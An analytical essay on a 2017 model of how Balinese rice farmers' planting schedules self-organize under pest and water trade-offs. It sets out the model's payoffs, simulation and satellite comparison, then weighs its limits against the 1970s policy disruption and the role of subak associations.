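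*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) starts with two farmers who can each plant on one of two dates. A full harvest is worth 1. The downstream farmer loses w to water shortage if both plant on the same date, and each farmer loses p to pests if they plant on different dates.

| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
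| Same date | 1 | 1 − w | 2 − w |
| Different dates | 1 − p | 1 − p | 2 − 2p |

Planting together gives the larger total harvest if p is greater than w/2. Lansing and colleagues conclude that it is then in both farmers' interest, but by these payoffs the downstream farmer gains only if p is greater than w. For example, if w is 0.6 and p is 0.4, planting together raises the total from 1.2 to 1.4 but lowers the downstream harvest from 0.6 to 0.4. The upstream farmer would have to give up some water for both to benefit from the agreement. Consistent with the game, a survey of 150 farmers found that those upstream worried more about pests, while those in the middle and downstream worried more about water.

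The larger model places 10,000 farmers on a grid and gives each one of four planting schedules at random. A farmer's harvest is

H = 5 − a/(0.1 + f_p) − b f_w,

where f_p is the share of farmers within two fields who follow the same schedule, f_w is the share of farmers in the whole region who do, and a and b set the severity of pests and water shortage. After each harvest, farmers copy the schedule of whichever of their four nearest neighbours did best, and a few change schedules at random.

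In the model, a schedule becomes more rewarding as more of a farmer's close neighbours adopt it (reinforcing feedback), but less rewarding as more of the region does (balancing feedback). With a = 0.5 and b = 9.6, a farmer in the random starting pattern harvests about 1.2. If all the neighbours follow the farmer's schedule but only a quarter of the region does, the harvest is about 2.1. If the whole region followed one schedule, water shortage would destroy the crop. The farmers therefore do best when each patch shares a schedule and different patches follow different ones.

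In the simulations, such patches formed within about ten harvests, and average yields rose quickly. Yields rose just as fast when farmers copied the schedule that most of their neighbours used, so the result does not depend on farmers imitating their most successful neighbour, which people in the network experiments did not do. Copying a random neighbour gave poorer harvests.

Lansing and colleagues compared the simulated patches with satellite images of six rice-growing regions, using the colour of the fields to identify their stage of growth. In both the images and the model, patch sizes roughly followed a power law. In the Gianyar region, the number of patches above a given size was proportional to that size to the power −0.93, so doubling the size roughly halved the number. Similarity between fields also declined with distance in much the same way in the model and the images.

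The match shows that farmers who adjust to pests and water could produce the observed pattern, but not that they did. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that power laws arise for many reasons and also occur in wild vegetation. Their model also fits only when b is about 20 times a. If water shortage matters much more than that, the patches stay small, and if it matters less, the grid eventually divides into four large blocks. The researchers set both numbers in advance, and nothing in the model moves the ratio towards 20. We therefore need a separate explanation for why the real terraces should be so close to this balance, or measurements of actual losses to pests and drought. The images also show when farmers planted, but not how much they harvested or why they chose that time.

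A policy change in the 1970s provides a more direct test. The authorities told farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as possible, which ended the coordinated schedules. By 1977, farmers were growing the new rice on 70 per cent of the terraces in southern Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years officials reported pest outbreaks and chaos in the water schedules. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting together. Because the rice varieties also changed, it is hard to attribute the initial damage to timing alone, but the recovery after farmers coordinated again supports the model's account.

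The farmers also set rules deliberately, which the model leaves out. They belong to associations called subaks, which have existed since the 11th century and range from fewer than 50 members to more than 600. The members agree on planting dates at meetings, and leaders of neighbouring subaks negotiate when they share water. The simulated farmers find good schedules without meetings, so coordination could have begun that way, but the model cannot show whether it would have lasted. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* suggests that differences in yield between groups helped spread the practices and rituals of the more successful ones. Its evidence comes from existing literature and hypothetical scenarios. The idea could be tested more directly with records of which subaks changed their practices and whose they adopted.
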